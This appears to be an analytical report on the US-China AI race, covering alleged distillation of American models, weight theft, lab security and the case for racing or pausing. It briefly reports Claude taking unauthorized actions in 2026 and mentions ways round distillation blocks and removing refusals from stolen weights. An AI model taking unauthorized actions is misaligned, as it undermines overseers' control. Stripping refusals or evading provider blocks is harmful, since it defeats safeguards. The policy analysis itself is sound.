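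Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence. Some evidence did come from outside the government. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got that text. Claude's answers are widespread on the internet, so a developer could collect many of them by accident.

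The dates also make the accusation less plausible. Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone between 12 June and about 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. That left very little time for Fable to be the main source of K3's abilities. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, which would fit what Kratsios said.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the fullest official account in a joint advisory on 8 September. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, and that DeepSeek had used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said distillation was the core of these companies'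 development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that Beijing tacitly encouraged it without directing it.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this reply and some of the alleged methods. The agencies described resellers known as "transfer stations", software that automatically found another route when a provider blocked one, and attempts to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning.

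There is stronger evidence that the companies collected these answers than that their progress depends on them. American providers can see from their account and request records that somebody is harvesting answers, even if they sometimes blame the wrong company. Investigators could measure how much the answers improved a Chinese model only if they knew how its developer trained it, and ideally they would compare it with a version trained without the answers.

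The House committees' report in November made the stronger claim, that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The chairmen, both Republicans, cite federal investigations as their source on the extraction. Their committees also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so they may have evidence the public cannot see. The companies they examined in detail were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models, so they can explain why those models are attractive but probably know little about how Chinese developers trained them.

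Distillation also copies less than theft does. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so far behind in building exploits. One possible reason is that American providers block many hacking requests, so another model can learn little of that skill from their answers. Stolen weights would include the skill, and a thief could remove the trained refusals. Axios reports that Kratsios has also argued that distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at detecting distillation. CISA recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training.

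War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, published an argument that distillation cuts the computing needed for training so much that chip export controls cannot preserve a lead by themselves. That is plausible for training, but a distilled model still needs chips to serve users, as Moonshot found when it had to turn people away.

### When protecting the weights preserves a lead

The worked example gives a fairly clear answer if the leader improves faster than the follower. Each theft resets the gap to zero, after which it grows again by 3 points a year. At a rate of 0.5 thefts a year, the average time since the last theft is two years, so over a long period the average gap is

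3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points.

If better security halves the rate of theft, the average gap doubles to 12 points. Protecting the weights preserves a lead in this case because the leader's research is faster and only needs time to take effect.

If both sides instead gain 15 points a year, the leader keeps its original 5-point lead until the first theft, which comes after two years on average. Halving the rate of theft extends that average to four years. The delay may be very valuable, but after the theft only faster research, more chips or a slower rival could restore the lead.

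The 12-point gap may also be unachievable in practice. At 15 points a year, it is almost ten months of progress, and open-weight models have recently been four to eight months behind. If distillation, published research and departing employees already keep the gap that small, a company with weights that were impossible to steal would still not get much further ahead. It would also have to protect its methods and detect customers who were collecting its models' answers for distillation.

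Weight security still has value for a company with an equally fast rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the foundation for protecting insights, partly because the weights reveal some of them. The months it preserves can also be useful beyond competition. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for network defenders to prepare. If someone had stolen and published Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers could have had it while the companies with early access were still starting to look for flaws. Without a theft, those companies had about five months before a free model reportedly caught up, though the safety gained depends on how many flaws they fixed.

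## The case for racing to a lead, premise by premise

Many American officials, and some of the people who build AI, think the United States must stay ahead of China and should therefore go faster. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. A lead in AI gives a country either a decisive advantage over its rivals or the time to make AI safe.
2. Going faster produces a lead.
3. The leader can keep its lead.
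4. The leader will use it well.

If all four premises are true, a country that can lead should race. Keeping the lead depends on secure weights, because a rival that copies the leader's best model catches up without doing the research.

### What a lead is supposed to bring

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost all mental work, would pack decades of military research into a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. In 100 hours of ground war, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,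 even against a nuclear power, since the leader might be able to find its rival's submarines and shoot down its missiles. If AI sped up AI research enough, even a lead of a few months might be decisive.

He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could slow down at a dangerous moment to check its systems, whereas one two months ahead probably wouldn't dare.

The military claim holds only if AI improves very suddenly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the claim for the sake of argument, but point out that if AI strengthened a country's forces gradually, other countries would have time to build their own systems or interfere. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy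 and alliances matter too. These are fair questions about a lead that is currently a matter of months. But Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, and a smaller advantage might still be worth competing for.

It is also unclear how large a lead a developer gains by moving fast, because its followers soon acquire some of what it achieves. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put American companies six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought the lead could be around 18 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models. On those figures, distillation has cut the American lead by between half and two-thirds, without any theft of weights. Anthropic wants a ban on large-scale distillation, so it has a reason to give a high estimate of the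 loss, and outsiders have no good way to check his figures.

The case for racing also assumes that the leading country would use its lead well. Katzke and Futerman observe that the few people in control of a superintelligent system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race adds to the danger because the work has to be quick and secret, and very strict security would leave even fewer people able to see what the project was doing.

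### How the advocates deal with theft

Aschenbrenner's advice to race depends on locking down the laboratories, and he thought they were not on track to do it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he wrote that AI companies could barely keep out amateurs, and that they compared their security with that of ordinary start-ups when the right comparison was with national defence projects. Unless this changed soon, he expected China to steal the methods American companies were developing and match their models. He thought it would be worse still if China stole the weights of a model that could do AI research, because China could then start its own rapid cycle of improvement and might overtake the United States by taking less care.

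His remark about amateurs is out of date. Several developers now claim to stop most criminals, though none publicly promises to stop the best state hackers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also wants American companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with China. He believes an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risks, and that coordination could provide that time without giving up the American lead.

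That plan also needs secure weights, because a slower leader gives a thief more time with each model before a better one replaces it. In March 2025, Amodei said he assumed that foreign spies had already had some success at American AI companies, and that they sometimes wanted only a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. One purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights", as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

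President Trump rejects slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration restricts exports of the best chips and has accused Chinese companies of distillation, but it has mostly left American companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord from September 2026. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* objects that going faster without stopping spies gives them better technology to steal.

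### Whether spies are already inside

Jacob Coxon, the person behind that headline, did pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a podcast interview soon afterwards, he said he was 90 per cent confident that China already had spies at both companies. He concluded that a larger American lead would not be worth much, because China could take the advances whenever it liked.

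World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Triolo has a point, at least about the 90% figure, because a pre-training researcher knows how carefully his employers vet people but has no special way of recognising a spy. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), Coxon said that employees talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also judges it likely that foreign powers have penetrated the laboratories, but this is another guess and adds little support.

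Still, the former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets makes the claim plausible. But a spy would matter for the race only if they could reach the weights or the most important methods, and a spy in the wrong department might reach neither.

The claim could also do harm. Researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans do, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3. If their employers came to treat them all as suspects, the United States would lose some of the people who gave it a lead. Coxon said he did not want a witch-hunt and asked for background checks on staff, though he expects the United States will eventually bar Chinese citizens from these jobs.

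### Securing the laboratories before racing

Someone who still wants to race can answer, as Aschenbrenner does, that the laboratories should improve their security first. This works only if the security is ready before the models that most need it, and if building it delays the leader by no more than the length of its lead.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wants American laboratories to have the option of RAND's highest security level within three years, according to the talk *Security*. That is several times as long as the present American lead, so the timing looks tight. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that bringing the data-centre supply chain home from China will also take years, and that parts bought in the meantime could hide equipment for spying or sabotage.

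Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much effort security takes. After its models took unauthorised actions in 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, was replacing outside software with its own, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security projects.

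None of this was ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a share price can move for many reasons. But security that could stop a major state would be a heavier burden. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it would slow research a lot, including research on safety. Katzke and Futerman add that isolation and constant surveillance could put off talented people, and that gathering a project in a few secure places makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

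Small losses of speed matter when the race is close. In the earlier example of a stolen lead, the leader gained 15 points a year and its rival 12. Strict security that slowed the leader by a tenth would cut its margin from 3 points a year to 1.5. Security that halves the margin has to prevent more than half of the thefts to leave the leader better off. It might well do so, since an unprotected leader could lose every model it builds. Even so, "secure first, then race" would mean a slower race than its supporters sometimes imply.

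### One stolen model and the means to make the next

Another reply is that a thief gets one model, while the leader keeps the ability to make the next. This is a good answer as long as the leader's methods stay secret, its next model arrives soon, and the stolen model does not help much with AI research.

The last of these conditions is becoming harder to meet. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a review by METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. If that is right, the weights file now contains part of the ability to make the next model.

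In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in April 2025, a leading American company uses a model called Agent-2 to speed up its research, and Chinese spies steal the weights in February 2027. The Chinese developer has fewer chips, so it doesn't overtake the American company. But it is only a couple of months behind when the American company finds signs that a later model may be untrustworthy and has to decide whether to slow down.

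This scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a theft is, but it does separate two cases that the reply treats as one. If Agent-2 had been good only at writing emails, its theft would have been merely embarrassing. Because it could do research, the thief gained something like a research staff along with the model. The Chinese developer still needed chips to run the model.

### Chips as the lead that a thief cannot copy

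Amodei's argument depends heavily on chips. He says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American ones. An Anthropic policy paper cites an analysis in which the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. If China had only Huawei's chips, the United States had only Nvidia's, and both had the same stolen model, the United States could run 25 copies for every Chinese copy in 2026 and 50 in 2027.

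The real ratio is less lopsided, because China does not depend on Huawei alone. According to the same policy paper, Chinese laboratories smuggle American chips and rent others in foreign data centres. The American government also allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25 per cent surcharge, although a senior official called the quantity trivial.

Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024. He thought China could make good enough chips, though perhaps at two to three times the cost for the same performance. He also thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. In the previous decade, China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic more broadly of treating its beliefs about China as a matter of faith and ignoring evidence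 against them.

Chips would keep the leader ahead after a theft only if export controls held for years and the leader's advantage came from running a model on a huge scale. The controls might hold that long. The advantage probably does come from scale in research and the economy, but not in cyberattacks. A leader with 25 times as many chips would therefore be ahead in most respects but still vulnerable to cyberattacks that use its own stolen model.

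### Whether a theft could calm a rival

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for anyone racing to superintelligence. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they will keep up. But if good security prevents theft, rivals who believe that superintelligence would put them at the leader's mercy have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals would respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the chip supply chain and the secret corruption of a rival's models. A saboteur has to know how far a project has got and where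 its computers are, so a spy inside the project could help a rival wreck the model as well as copy it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

This suggests an odd defence of weak security, which is that a rival with a copy of the leader's model has less reason to attack because it is not about to fall helplessly behind. There is a loose nuclear precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, whereas the Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan that it saw as preserving American dominance.

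But several things would have to be true for theft to have this effect. The rival would have to believe that it could keep stealing models or build the next one itself, because one old copy would not reassure it for long. It would need enough chips to use the stolen model, and it would have to run the model carefully and keep it away from criminals. The victim would also have to stay calm after discovering the theft, which would be difficult.

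Even if a theft did reduce the fear of attack, it would leave two rivals very close together. Katzke and Futerman consider a rival that holds back because it expects to win, and conclude that the race would then be too close to leave any margin for safety. Stafford and colleagues, whose modelling is also in Hatz's review, find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. This reply also doesn't support racing for a lead, because it works only if the lead has gone.

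### Spending a lead on safety

The most attractive reason for seeking a lead is that the leader could use part of it to slow down and work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that democracies with a two-year lead over China might use six months of it to make sure what they built was safe, though he added that the idea might prove futile. Aschenbrenner similarly imagines a six-month delay at the most dangerous stage, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead.

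If nobody steals anything, a leader that is 24 months ahead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. The table shows the gap in months of the leader's usual progress, on the assumption that the rival can use a stolen model at once.

| Lead before the pause | When the rival steals the model | Rival's speed | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Never | Same as the leader's | Leader 18 months ahead |
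| 9 months | Never | Same | Leader 3 months ahead |
| 24 months | As the pause begins | Same | Rival 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | As the pause begins | Half | Rival 3 months ahead |
| 24 months | As the pause ends | Any | Level |

If the theft comes as the pause begins, the size of the original lead makes no difference. The leader has stopped work on a model it considers unsafe to develop further, while a less careful thief continues developing the same model. That may be worse than if the leader had never built the model, because the thief would have had to reach this stage by itself. A shortage of chips would slow the thief but not make it more careful.

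The leader could share what it learned during the pause, and a thief that feared losing control of its copy would have good reason to use it. But the thief would still have to retrain or restrict the stolen model just when it had finally caught up.

Hatz reports that Ord rejects plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expects key ideas to leak even from well-guarded laboratories, so rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for that work. Safety research finished before the dangerous model exists doesn't need a lead. But Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about today's problems. If he is right, some of that research can't start early.

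The leads available now are also much smaller than two years. Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that size, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Such a lead could not provide the extra year or two he wants for safety work. That time would have to come from an agreement to slow down together, or from a much larger lead than anyone has.

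### Not building what nobody can guard

A developer that can't protect a model could decide not to train it yet. Amodei's proposed legislation would apply a similar rule to all developers by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improved to match. Anthropic's delay is a small voluntary example, because the security work comes before the weights exist.

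The usual objection is that China would build the model anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might reason about this. It believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should build. But the example leaves out theft. Suppose there is also a 15 per cent chance that a rival steals the finished system and either loses control of it or uses it to dominate others. The total risk of building is then

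0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235, or 23.5 per cent,

and holding back becomes the safer choice. All these figures are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the answer again. They do show that a government can't settle the matter by asking only what its rival would do without it. It also has to ask what its rival would do with a copy.

Coxon has another answer to the objection. He thinks a good part of China's progress comes from copying American models, so China would slow down too if American laboratories did. Restraint by one country is safe only if this is largely true. If Chinese developers can improve nearly as fast by themselves, they would catch up.

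In theory, weak security alone might lead to restraint. Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, argues that if anyone could easily steal any model, hardly anyone would pay to train one because doing so would give them no advantage. The real world is far from that. In November 2026 investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock market debut despite the risk of theft. A model can earn a lot of money before anyone steals it, and afterwards too.

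Restraint by both countries is a stronger proposal than restraint by one. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example both get 10 points if both hold back, and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. For a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, the average results are

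holding back: 10*p*;

racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so these states need only a little trust.

The case for racing depends on the score for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at only 2 because they expect the winner of a race to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner would set it much higher. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. He considers hopes for a treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it and win. The risk of theft weakens his argument, because winning alone is worth less if the loser can copy the winner's model.
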